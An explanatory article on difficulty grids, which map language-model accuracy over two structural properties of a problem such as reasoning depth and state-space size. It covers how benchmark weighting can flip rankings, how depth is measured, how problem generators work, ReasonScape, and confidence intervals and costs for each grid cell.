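# Difficulty grids: mapping language-model accuracy over structural dimensions of a problem

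## What is a difficulty grid, and what does a single score leave out?

A difficulty grid is a table that shows how a language model's accuracy varies with two properties of a problem. Each row is a value of one property, each column is a value of the other, and each cell shows how often the model correctly answers problems with that pair of values. For example, the rows might be the number of reasoning steps a puzzle needs, and the columns the number of situations the puzzle can be in. Researchers use grids to find out where a model starts to fail and which property causes the failure, because the usual single percentage shows neither.

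A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, or a few digits. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in thousands of tokens, and the amount of reasoning can greatly affect their accuracy. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 multiplications with up to 15 significant digits per number. At the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote about 8,700 tokens per problem and got 97.8% right. At the lowest, it wrote about 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2% right. An accuracy figure therefore describes a model at particular settings, and a grid needs the same settings in every cell.

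A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Grids usually rely on a generator, a program that produces new problems with known answers at whatever parameter values the tester requests. For example, if the tester requests a three-digit number times a four-digit number, the generator draws two random numbers of those lengths and computes their product. The lengths are structural dimensions, which are properties the test designer can set and compute from the form of the problem, without measuring how people or models perform on it. Accuracy as a function of two such dimensions is an accuracy surface, and a grid samples that surface at chosen points.

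### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose x and y are the two structural dimensions, p(x,y) is a model's accuracy in the cell at those values, and w(x,y) is the share of the test's problems that fall in that cell. The shares add up to 1. The benchmark score is then

S = Σ w(x,y) · p(x,y)

with the sum running over all cells. The model determines the p's. The w's come from whoever put the test together.

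In an invented example, a visitor stands in one of several numbered rooms. A list gives the next room for each room, and the task is to find where the visitor ends up after a certain number of moves. Each move depends on the one before, so the number of moves is the reasoning depth (the length of the longest chain of dependent inference steps leading to the answer). The state-space size is the total number of rooms, including any the visitor can't reach from the start. Each cell gives model A's accuracy followed by model B's, in percent.

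| Reasoning depth | 10 rooms | 30 rooms | 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 moves | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 20 / 100 |
| 10 moves | 100 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 20 / 60 |
| 20 moves | 100 / 20 | 60 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

Both models score 60 when all cells are weighted equally. Model A handles chains of every tested length but often fails when there are many rooms, while Model B handles any number of rooms but often fails on long chains. For a 20-move problem in 10 rooms, A is the better choice because it is always right and B is right one time in five. For a 5-move problem in 100 rooms, B is the better choice. A third model that scored 60 in all nine cells would have the same average, even though its accuracy would not vary with chain length or the number of rooms.

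Now change the mix of problems. If 60% of them have 10 rooms, 30% have 30 and 10% have 100, with the depths still in equal shares, A scores 80 and B stays at 60. Apply the same tilt to the depths instead and B leads by 80 to 60. Neither model has changed a single answer. Writing out the gap between the two scores shows when this can happen:

S_A − S_B = Σ w(x,y) · [p_A(x,y) − p_B(x,y)]

If model A is at least as accurate as model B in every cell, no weighted average of the cells can put B ahead. But if each model is more accurate in some cells, which one has the higher average depends on the mix of problems. This is the case in the table above, where each model is more accurate in three cells and they tie in the rest.

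A test's weights can be an unintended result of how its problems were chosen. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplications of seven sizes, from one digit times one digit up to three times four. They included every possible pair for the three smallest sizes and a random sample for the rest, so two-digit times two-digit problems make up 8,100 of the total, nearly half. For Google's Gemma-4-E2B, they report 40% accuracy at that size, then 18% at 2×3 digits, 11.6% at 2×4, 2.6% at 3×3 and 0.8% at 3×4. The same answers have two valid averages over those five sizes, about 25% if each problem counts equally and under 15% if each size does.

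Changing the weights can also change which method or model ranks first on real data. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) studies search methods that pick out skills for AI agents, and its main score pools three kinds of query in very unequal numbers (774, 411 and 50). When it varied the balance between the two larger kinds, one method led when the largest kind was given no weight, and another led once that kind had at least half the weight. *BenchScope* (2026) tested random weights on a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. A different model took first place in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven, which is why the paper calls the top spot "a weighting convention". The membership of the top ten was more stable. Dropping one of the six benchmarks moved the leader down to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

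One response is to choose the weights deliberately. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) derives a formula for them, starting from workers' stated preferences. This is sensible when a buyer or laboratory needs one number, but anyone whose problems differ from the assumed mix needs the individual accuracies (the p's), which a grid reports.

### Tables that look like grids

Many benchmarks already publish more than a total score. A table of accuracy by subject, such as algebra, chemistry and law, can be very useful. But subjects have no order, and a problem generator cannot increase the amount of law in a question by a fixed step. Problems in different subjects also differ in many ways at once. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that mathematics benchmarks generally have this last problem, since nesting depth, operator type and branching all vary together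 from problem to problem, so a wrong answer cannot be traced to any one of them.

Tiers labelled easy, medium and hard are ordered, but they often raise several properties together. In the room puzzle, the easy tier might be 5 moves in 10 rooms, the medium tier 10 moves in 30 rooms, and the hard tier 20 moves in 100 rooms. Those cells form the diagonal of the table, where A and B both score 100, 60 and 20, so two models with opposite weaknesses still look identical. Some tiers are also defined by how often people or earlier models got the problems wrong. Difficulty is then partly a record of past performance, and it explains little about why the next model fails. *X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing difficulty from a formal specification of each problem, and it reports success-rate surfaces that separate models with similar scores on standard benchmarks.

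A one-parameter sweep, which varies one structural dimension and holds the others fixed, comes closest to a grid. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tests models on 100 additions of two random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except one that could run code. Patil and colleagues swept nine properties of algebra problems one at a time, keeping the other eight at their minimum. This was reasonable, because crossing all nine properties at just three levels each would produce 19,683 cells and, at the study's 50 problems per level, require nearly a million problems.

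Sweeps miss the interior of the grid. In the room puzzle, one sweep along the top row and another down the left column would reveal the difference between A and B, but together they cover only five of the nine cells. A model that solved every problem in those five could still fail every problem that is both deep and large, so its equal-weight average over the whole grid could be anywhere from 56 to 100.

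A sweep can also merge cases that a grid keeps apart. For example, a sweep over the total number of digits would pool two-digit by four-digit multiplication with three-digit by three-digit multiplication, because both involve six digits. Bolton and colleagues report that Gemma's accuracy was 11.6% on 1,000 problems of the first kind and 2.6% on 3,000 of the second, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled accuracy of about 5% would have hidden this difference.

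### History: two grids from 2023

The best-known early grid tested retrieval. In November 2023 Greg Kamradt hid a short statement, the "needle", in a long document, the "haystack", and asked a model to find it. A typical needle recommends eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park. Kamradt's code, *Needle In A Haystack*, repeats the test at many document lengths and needle positions. The resulting heat map has length on one axis and position on the other. Both are structural dimensions, since a program can set them exactly without any information about the model.

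Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show GPT-4's results on a grid of 15 document lengths by 15 needle positions, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with twice as many runs at the larger lengths. Recall began to fall in long documents when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Neither a long document nor an early position was enough by itself to lower recall. For Claude 2.1 he used 35 lengths and 35 positions, with the positions concentrated near the beginning and end of the document, and accuracy fell as the documents grew to 200,000 tokens.

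Newer models now answer correctly across almost the whole map. Developers still run the needle test as a basic check on new designs, as the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) does up to 128,000 tokens, but a map full of correct answers is weak evidence of anything more. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that models with near-perfect needle scores became less reliable on other simple tasks as the input got longer. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes a "deceptive saturation" during training, in which the needle score levelled off while the probability the model assigned to the correct answer was still rising.

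Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, replaced the needle with a run of consecutive words that meets a stated condition, such as alphabetical order. They made the task harder in several ways, such as by adding near-miss decoys. Frontier models that did well on the baseline versions mostly did much worse on the harder ones. The design changes one or two features at a time from a baseline, so it gives separate comparisons rather than a grid.

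The other precursor, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), plotted multiplication accuracy by the number of digits in each factor, up to five by five. On three-digit by three-digit problems, GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT got 55%. On four-digit by four-digit problems, GPT-4 got only 4% right, in the figures that Patil and colleagues cite. Dziri and colleagues used the same layout for logic puzzles, crossing the number of houses with the number of attributes per house. Their third task, picking numbers from a list, varied only the length of the list, so it was a sweep. They took the collapse in accuracy on all three tasks as a sign that models of this type might be inherently limited on problems with many dependent parts.

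The multiplication results are badly out of date. In late 2024 Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo that OpenAI's o1 struggled beyond nine digits, while the earlier GPT-4o had struggled at four. In the June 2026 update of an informal check in *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven fixed products right in all five attempts, including a product of two nine-digit numbers. Seven products are too few to make a grid, and nearly all of them pair factors of equal length, but they are enough to show that the limit seen in 2023 was specific to the models of that year.

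Researchers have also built grids with other axes. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) cross the length of the factors with the number of non-zero digits, and present the same problems as text, images and audio. They also multiply the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits to get a single "arithmetic load", and find that accuracy is often close to zero once the load passes 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. By this measure, 47 × 36 has a load of 16 and 40 × 30 has a load of 8, although a grid of digit counts alone puts both problems in the same cell.

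## How are depth, expression complexity, execution time and state-space size measured?

Anyone can count the digits in a multiplication problem, but people can reasonably disagree on how many steps or operators a logic puzzle or simulated machine has. The same formula may have depth 4 in one study and depth 1 in another, so two grids with the same axis labels may not be comparable.

### Operators and nesting

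Take the logical formula ((a∧b)∨¬c)→d. Each letter stands for a statement that is true or false, and the symbols mean "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). The simplest measure of expression complexity is the number of operators, which is four here. Another is nesting depth, which a program can compute from the inside out. A single letter has depth 0, and each operator adds one to the depth of its deepest part:

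depth(operator applied to parts) = 1 + max(depth of each part)

So a∧b and ¬c each have depth 1, (a∧b)∨¬c has depth 2, and the whole formula has depth 3. In a tree diagram of the formula, with → at the top and the letters at the bottom, the depth is the number of operators on the longest path from top to bottom.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) instead defines depth as the maximum level of nested parentheses, which would give this formula a depth of 2. The two definitions can give very different depths for the same expression. The paper's shallow arithmetic problems are chains of 50 small expressions joined by plus signs, with at most two levels of parentheses. If each plus sign joins two terms and the additions run from left to right, the same chain has a nesting depth of at least 49.

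Depth and operator count also depend on how many terms an operator can join. If "and" joins exactly two terms, a∧b∧c∧d∧e is shorthand for (((a∧b)∧c)∧d)∧e, which has four operators and depth 4. Grouping the terms as (a∧b)∧(c∧(d∧e)) still takes four operators but reduces the depth to 3. If "and" can join any number of terms, the formula has one operator and depth 1. All three versions are true in exactly the same cases. The convention can change within a study. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) uses two-term operators for arithmetic, but its second task, ListOps, has operators such as "maximum" that take two or three arguments.

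Patil and colleagues define tree depth as the longest path from root to leaf, but their worked example doesn't fit this definition. They give 3+7\*(6+5\*(2+5\*(3+3\*4))) as an expression of depth 6, but its longest path has eight operators. Counting nested parentheses doesn't give 6 either, since they are only three deep.

Operator count and depth constrain each other. When every operator joins two parts, an expression of depth d has at least d operators and at most 2^d − 1. Depth 3 allows three to seven operators, for example, so a grid that crosses the two measures has some cells that no expression can fill. To fill the others, the generator in *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) lists every tree shape with the requested operator count and depth, then adds operators, variables and numbers. It rejects subexpressions such as X−X and X×1, which would add operators but hardly any work. *Improved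 Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses balanced trees, in which the number of operators fixes the depth. Balanced trees are fine for a sweep, but results on them can't show whether a model fails because there are more operations or because the chains are longer.

Axes are correlated when problems with a high value on one tend to have a high value on the other. A designer can reduce the correlation by including problems that break the pattern. For example, *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) counts depth and operators separately, so (1+1)\*(1\*0) and 1\*(1\*0) both have depth 2, but the first has three operators and the second has two. A third quantity can still change along with both axes. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) crossed three, four or five operands with three, four or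 five levels of nesting, and the number of characters in an expression depended on both. The same thing happens when a benchmark merges several properties into one difficulty score. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) merged graph size, graph density and question complexity, and its harder graph problems also had longer prompts.

Expression complexity can also mean the kinds of operator a problem allows, which the generator ScaleLogic controls separately from depth. The LoCM score in *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) weights operators by kind, but the weights were chosen by how well the score tracked model accuracy, so the score is not purely structural.

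### Reasoning depth

For an arithmetic expression, reasoning depth equals nesting depth if evaluating one operator counts as one step. For a logic puzzle, a program can measure depth by starting from the given facts, which have depth 0, and applying every rule it can. The conclusions from this first round have depth 1, new conclusions from the next round have depth 2, and so on. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) uses this definition. In one of its examples, statements 0 and 2 are facts, one rule derives statement 4 from both of them, and another derives statement 3 from statement 4, so statement 3 has depth 2.

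A statement that doesn't follow from the facts has no proof to measure, so Vompa and Tammet count the rounds until the program runs out of new conclusions. An earlier convention had left most unprovable problems shallow by this count, which could have let a model use depth as a clue to the answer. Random rules also rarely produce long chains, so Vompa and Tammet kept generating problems until they had 50,000 training examples for each combination of depth and answer.

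Depth is the number of steps in a proof's longest chain, which can be smaller than the total number of steps. If two three-step chains each supply a premise for one final step, the proof has seven steps but a depth of four. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels its problems by total steps, which it calls proof size. In 58.8% of the problems, the longest chain is shorter than the proof size. Only 2.1% of the problems with proof size 7 contain a seven-step chain.

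Depth also leaves out the alternatives a solver may have to try. A straight corridor and a maze with three exits from every room can both have a five-step solution, but the maze has 3^5 = 243 five-step routes. Planning researchers often measure the length of the shortest solution, and finding it can require a wide search. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) used breadth-first search, which explores all shorter plans before any longer ones. The search solved only 126 of 200 block-stacking puzzles within a fixed budget, and the analysis excluded the other 74 because they had no reliable length.

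### Requested and realised depth

Most generators set the depth by choosing a proof of the requested length, giving the model the proof's premises, and adding distractors. This guarantees that a proof of that length exists, but there may be a shorter one.

Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, give an example with the premises a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f, and the goal f. The planted proof derives b, then c, and so on up to f, in five steps. If the solver may also merge two implications into one, inferring a→c from a→b and b→c, there are 42 minimal proofs. Each has five steps, but no step appears in all of them. Some have a depth of three instead of five, because the solver can derive b, b→d and d→f independently, then combine them in two more rounds.

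They therefore measured several properties of existing datasets, always relative to a stated set of inference rules. The table gives the averages of these properties for two datasets of logic problems labelled depth 5. A mandatory step is one that appears in every proof.

| Dataset | Depth of shallowest proof | Steps in smallest proof | Mandatory steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 |
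| FLD×2, depth 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 |

ProofWriter's problems need about as many steps as their labels indicate, while FLD×2's need far fewer. Part of the gap arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to a particular individual as a step. Without those steps, its planted proofs average 4.35 steps. In ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, 71% of the answers examined had no mandatory step, meaning one that every proof of the answer must include. Such answers can still be hard to reach. For example, if an answer has two ten-step proofs with no steps in common, no step is mandatory, but a solver still has to complete one of the proofs.

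Adding inference rules can change these counts only by making more steps avoidable. The finding that many FLD×2 steps are avoidable would therefore hold under a larger set of rules, but ProofWriter's good result might not.

Discarding problems that turn out too easy is wasteful when proofs are long. When Juran and colleagues planted 30-step proofs in propositional logic problems, only 5% of the problems needed all 30 steps. Their generator builds each proof backwards from the goal, avoids patterns known to create shortcuts, and checks the finished problem. It succeeded at least 99% of the time for proofs of 20 to 60 steps.

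They then tested models on problems in which every planted step was required. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 89% of the problems with one to three steps and 10% of those with 13 or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved them all, so the problems were solvable as written. A grid over this range would therefore not show where that model starts to fail.

### Configurations and steps of a machine

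A machine with two on/off switches and a counter that runs from 0 to 4 has 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 possible configurations. Suppose both switches start off, the counter starts at 0, and the machine follows two rules:

- If the counter is below 4, add 1 to it.
- If the counter is at 4, set it to 0 and flip both switches.

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A | off | off | off | off | off | on | on |
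| Switch B | off | off | off | off | off | on | on |
| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The switches always match, so the machine can reach only 10 of its 20 configurations, and it returns to its starting configuration after 10 steps. If one switch had started on and the other off, the machine would have cycled through the other 10. The state-space size is 20 if it includes all possible configurations and 10 if it includes only those reachable from the starting one.

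Counting the possible configurations takes only a multiplication. To count the reachable ones, a program follows the rules from the start and lists every configuration it meets until nothing new appears, which can take very long for a large machine. But the number of possible configurations is easy to inflate. Adding a third switch that no rule mentions would raise it from 20 to 40 and leave the reachable number at 10.

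Execution length is the number of steps the machine runs, and it too can overstate the work. This machine can run for 1,003 steps, but anyone who notices the loop can tell that it will end up where it was after three. The number of moves in the room puzzle can overstate the work in the same way. With 10 rooms and a fixed list of next rooms, the visitor must re-enter some room within ten moves, and the route repeats from then on. A 20-move problem in 10 rooms may therefore need fewer than 20 look-ups, while one in 100 rooms may need all 20.

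Juran and colleagues found a related gap in a dataset about moving objects between seven boxes. When five or more operations affected the box in question, its final contents depended on only some of them in 94% of cases, because later operations overwrote earlier ones.

What counts as one step depends on how the machine is described. If changing the counter and flipping each switch were separate steps, the ten-step loop would take 14 steps. Text length also does not reliably indicate execution length. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the written expressions have at most three levels of nesting, but some of their functions call themselves repeatedly and produce much longer executions.

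Run time in seconds depends on the processor and on how the program is written, and fewer steps don't always take less time. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, Cook and Mitchell's 1997 survey of logic solvers, points out that complex methods for shrinking a search often fail to make it faster, because each step takes more work. ChomskyBench uses program run time, so its axis differs from that of a benchmark that counts machine steps.

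### Why a larger problem can be easier

Two instances of the logic problem 3-SAT can have state spaces of the same size but differ in difficulty. Each instance has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "a or b or not c". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With 50 variables there are 2^50 possible choices, about a million billion, however many clauses there are.

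Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed that randomly generated problems can be very hard, but only at certain ratios of clauses to variables. Cook and Mitchell describe the results for a standard solver that guesses a variable's value, works out the consequences, and backtracks if it meets a contradiction. The experiment measured effort by counting the procedure's recursive calls, not by timing it in seconds. Below a ratio of about 3, the solver finished most problems very quickly. Above 6, problems took somewhat more work. Problems between these ratios were much harder, with a peak near the ratio at which half of them have a solution. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) gives that ratio as about 4.267.

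With few clauses there are usually many solutions, so the solver soon finds one. With many clauses, wrong guesses soon lead to contradictions. Near the peak, solutions are rare or absent, but the solver may have to make many guesses before it can rule out a line of search. For 50 variables, a problem with 400 clauses (a ratio of 8) is therefore typically easier for this kind of solver than one with 215 (a ratio of 4.3).

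It's less clear that language models have the same peak. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran a newer solver on problems with 75 variables, and its effort peaked at a clause ratio near 4.26. They also asked language models to solve such problems and report how many guesses they had made, but these counts had no such peak. A model's own count is weak evidence about how it reached its answer. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the number of variables grew. A grid of variables against clause ratio can separate the effects of the two, but accuracy may not fall steadily as the ratio rises.

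### Difficulty estimated from results

Instead of measuring a problem's structure, researchers can estimate its difficulty from who gets it right. Item response theory is a family of statistical models for doing this, developed for educational tests. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker j an ability θ_j and each problem i a difficulty β_i:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

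If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and falls to about 27% if ability is one unit lower. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of right and wrong answers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses β for easiness instead of difficulty, so the sign of β is reversed.

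A common extension of the Rasch model multiplies θ_j − β_i by a discrimination value for each problem, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that these values differed roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, so the Rasch model's assumption that they are equal was a poor fit.

Ding, Deng and colleagues applied such methods to six datasets in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024). For mathematics competitions, they started from the percentage of students who solved each problem. For chess and programming, they used Glicko-2, a rating system that accounts for players' improvement over time. For the other three datasets, they used the answers of thousands of language models.

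Estimated difficulty can predict the performance of new models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked problems using thousands of models and divided them into ten groups. The accuracy of Qwen3 models, which weren't used in the ranking, fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. But a generator can't directly produce a problem with a requested β, because β is unknown until someone has tried the problem or a similar one.

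Another limitation of the Rasch model is that it gives each problem a single difficulty, so it predicts that the same problems will be hardest for every model. Models A and B in the room puzzle don't fit this prediction, because A does worse with many rooms and B with long chains. LSIRM adds a term for how well a particular model and problem match, which can represent such differences, but someone still has to work out what the problems that match a given model have in common.

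Structural measures often don't match estimated difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of reasoning steps and estimated difficulty in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 in MATH, which has harder competition problems. Extra steps could still make a problem harder, since the people who wrote these problems didn't hold other properties fixed. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models fail more often on problems with longer statements and solutions, but it doesn't determine whether length causes the failures or just accompanies harder mathematics.

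Debnath and colleagues took block-stacking puzzles and replaced the names of the relations between blocks with unfamiliar ones, which left every possible move and every shortest plan unchanged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. A grid based on plan length would put both versions of a puzzle in the same cell, even though the model was much less likely to solve the renamed version.

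## How is a grid filled, and how many problems does each cell need?

Wording alone can change a model's accuracy, as it did in the block-stacking puzzles, so anyone filling a grid has to control the wording, the format and the mix of answers as well as the two axes. Each cell also needs enough problems that its accuracy isn't mostly luck.

### Making a problem

A finite-state machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and fixed rules determine which state comes next. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, 2025) gave language models such machines to run. The prompt listed every rule, in sentences like "From cat, on action red, go to desk", and the model had to report where the actions led. The generator below makes similar problems for a grid whose axes are the number of states and the number of steps.

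```
make_problem(n_states, n_steps, i):
    seed the random source with (n_states, n_steps, i)
    states = pick n_states different nouns
    start  = pick one of the states
    answer = pick one of the states

    repeat:
        red   = a random loop through all the states
        fast  = a random one-to-one map from states to states
        moves = n_steps random choices of red or fast
        state = start
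        for each move in moves:
            state = where that move leads from state
    until state = answer

    rules = one sentence per rule, in random order
    return the text of rules, start and moves; and the answer
```

The tester sets the first two parameters, and i numbers the problems within a cell. The red rules form a single loop, so the machine can get from any state to any other, though a short run will visit only some of them.

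Both actions are one-to-one, so every state appears as a destination exactly twice in the list of rules. If the generator picked destinations freely, some states would appear more often than others, and a model could do better than chance by naming the most common one. One-to-one actions also ensure that two runs in different states will still be in different states after taking the same action. A model that has the wrong state can therefore return to the right answer only by making a second mistake.

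The generator picks the answer before it builds the machine, then tries new rules and moves until the run ends on that answer. This balances the answers. Otherwise, the start state would be the answer too rarely in one-move problems, because a red move always leads to a different state. A yes-or-no task can be balanced by making equal numbers of problems with each answer.

A second program should check the generator's answers. If the generator has a bug that only affects large machines, the wrong answer keys will look like a drop in the model's accuracy. For finite-state machines, the checker can be a few lines of independently written code. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) used a Python program to check each step a model took in running 116 random machines. For satisfiability problems, *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and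 Balwani, 2026) used a solver to establish the right label. A model that answered "satisfiable" also had to supply values that satisfied the formula, so it got no credit for only guessing the label correctly.

Testers can sometimes use existing generators instead of writing this code themselves. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100, with matching answer checkers, in areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games.

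### From text to score

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* that standard satisfiability tests often mix structural difficulty with surface difficulty such as length, wording and clause order. Shuffling the rules stops their order from revealing the route. Samiei and colleagues used common nouns for states and adjectives for actions so that word associations would not suggest the next state. Spacing can also matter. *Defining Difficulty In the Age of Reason* (2025) gives the example of a closing bracket and a multiplication sign, which can be one token when they touch and two when a space separates them. The template should therefore be the same in every cell. Differences in prompt length are harder to remove. With two actions, a 2-state machine needs four rules and a 40-state machine needs 80,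 so the prompt gets longer as the number of states increases.

The tester then sends each problem to the model with the same settings and extracts the answer. Asking for the answer between fixed tags, as Samiei and colleagues did, lets a program find it reliably. Some responses contain no usable answer, either because the model reached its output budget (the maximum number of tokens it may write) or because it did not follow the format. Sourav and Balwani recorded four outcomes: correct, wrong, cut off or looping, and unreadable.

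Wrong answers and unfinished ones should be reported separately because a cell's accuracy can change greatly depending on whether the unfinished ones are counted. Suppose a model gets 20 of 50 problems right and 5 wrong, and runs out of tokens on the other 25. Its accuracy is 40% on all problems but 80% on those it finished. The 80% is misleading as a measure of the cell because the unfinished problems are probably harder than the rest. Reporting 40% correct and 50% cut off shows both the model's accuracy on the whole cell and how often it ran out of tokens.

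### ReasonScape, a working system

ReasonScape automates most of this procedure. Its developer, Ravkine, describes it in *From Benchmarks to Cognitive Landscapes* (2025). ReasonScape's test suite, M12X, covers twelve domains, including arithmetic, sorting, dates and bracket matching. Each domain has its own generator with adjustable parameters. Sorting problems, for example, can vary in list length and in the number of changes between upper and lower case. Some tasks have three parameters, so a two-way grid shows only one slice of their results.

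The system computes each problem's random seed from its coordinates, as the pseudocode above does, so the same cell always produces the same problems in the same order. Samples are therefore nested, and a run of 5,000 problems begins with the same 1,000 as an earlier, smaller run. Ravkine stores the model's responses, so enlarging a sample requires running only the additional problems. Two models can also receive identical problems, which makes comparing them more precise. But a large run can't independently confirm a small one, because part of the data is the same.

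Ravkine gave models a budget of about 8,000 tokens for their reasoning and tracked which answers this limit cut off. The three-dimensional plots mark these truncated answers in red, and the leaderboard's heat maps get darker as truncation becomes more common. The software also corrects for guessing and calculates confidence intervals.

To save computation, a user can first test only the corners of the parameter space, then sample the interesting regions densely. The software can also keep adding problems until a result reaches a significance threshold or a safety limit. Stopping at significance makes false positives more likely, because each repeated check gives a chance difference another opportunity to cross the threshold. Stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough largely avoids this problem.

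In one unusual check on its generators, ReasonScape treats each problem's tokens as a signal and runs a Fourier analysis, which measures repeating patterns. This could reveal that problems from supposedly similar cells have different text, but it can't show that their answers are right or that the problems are equally difficult.

By October 2025, Ravkine had tested 41 models on more than two million problems, producing over 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 2,750 per problem. The tests ran on four consumer graphics cards over about two months. ReasonScape is one developer's project, so it is better evidence that large grids are affordable than that any particular accuracy surface is correct.

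### How precise is one cell?

A cell's accuracy is normally an estimate of the model's accuracy on all the problems the generator could produce in that cell. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guidance report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a wider population of similar questions like this from accuracy on a fixed set.

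The usual 95% confidence interval for k correct answers out of n, with p̂ = k/n, is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model gets all 50 problems right, this formula gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, as though there were no uncertainty left. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended intervals of this type for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested them on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found them too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Most grid cells are in this range, so their recommended alternatives are the better choice: a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is

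[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table applies it to cells of four sizes.

| Problems in the cell | 50% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70 | 70–97 | 84–100 |
| 50 | 37–63 | 79–96 | 93–100 |
| 100 | 40–60 | 83–94 | 96–100 |
| 380 | 45–55 | 87–93 | 99–100 |

Fifty problems per cell, the number in a benchmark called PetriBench, leave an uncertainty of about 13 points either way when accuracy is 50%. At that accuracy, the formula simplifies to a half-width of z/(2√(n + z²)). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

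n = 1.96²/(4 × 0.05²) − 1.96² ≈ 380

The width of a published error bar depends partly on its confidence level. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark with adjustable length, difficulty and distractors, uses 90% Wilson intervals (z = 1.645). For 25 correct answers out of 50, the half-width is 11 points at 90% confidence, compared with 13 at 95%.

A difference between two cells is less certain than either accuracy. Suppose a model scores 60% in one cell and 50% in the next, with 50 problems in each. The 95% interval for the difference is about 10 ± 19 points, so the true accuracies could easily be equal or in the opposite order. Detecting a real gap of this size 80% of the time would take about 385 problems in each cell.

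Large grids will also contain some misleading cells. In a 6×6 grid whose 95% intervals are independent and work exactly as intended, an average of 1.8 of the 36 intervals will miss the true accuracy, and there is an 84% chance that at least one will. One odd cell is therefore weak evidence of a real local rise or drop in accuracy, especially if the tester picked it out only after seeing the results.

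### What a full grid costs

A 6×6 grid needs 1,800 problems at 50 per cell and 13,680 at 380 per cell. Ravkine's reasoning models sometimes used more than 5,000 tokens per problem. At 5,000 each, 1,800 problems take 9 million tokens per model and 13,680 take 68.4 million. If a million tokens cost $10, that would be $90 or $684 per model, and running the larger set on ten models would cost $6,840.

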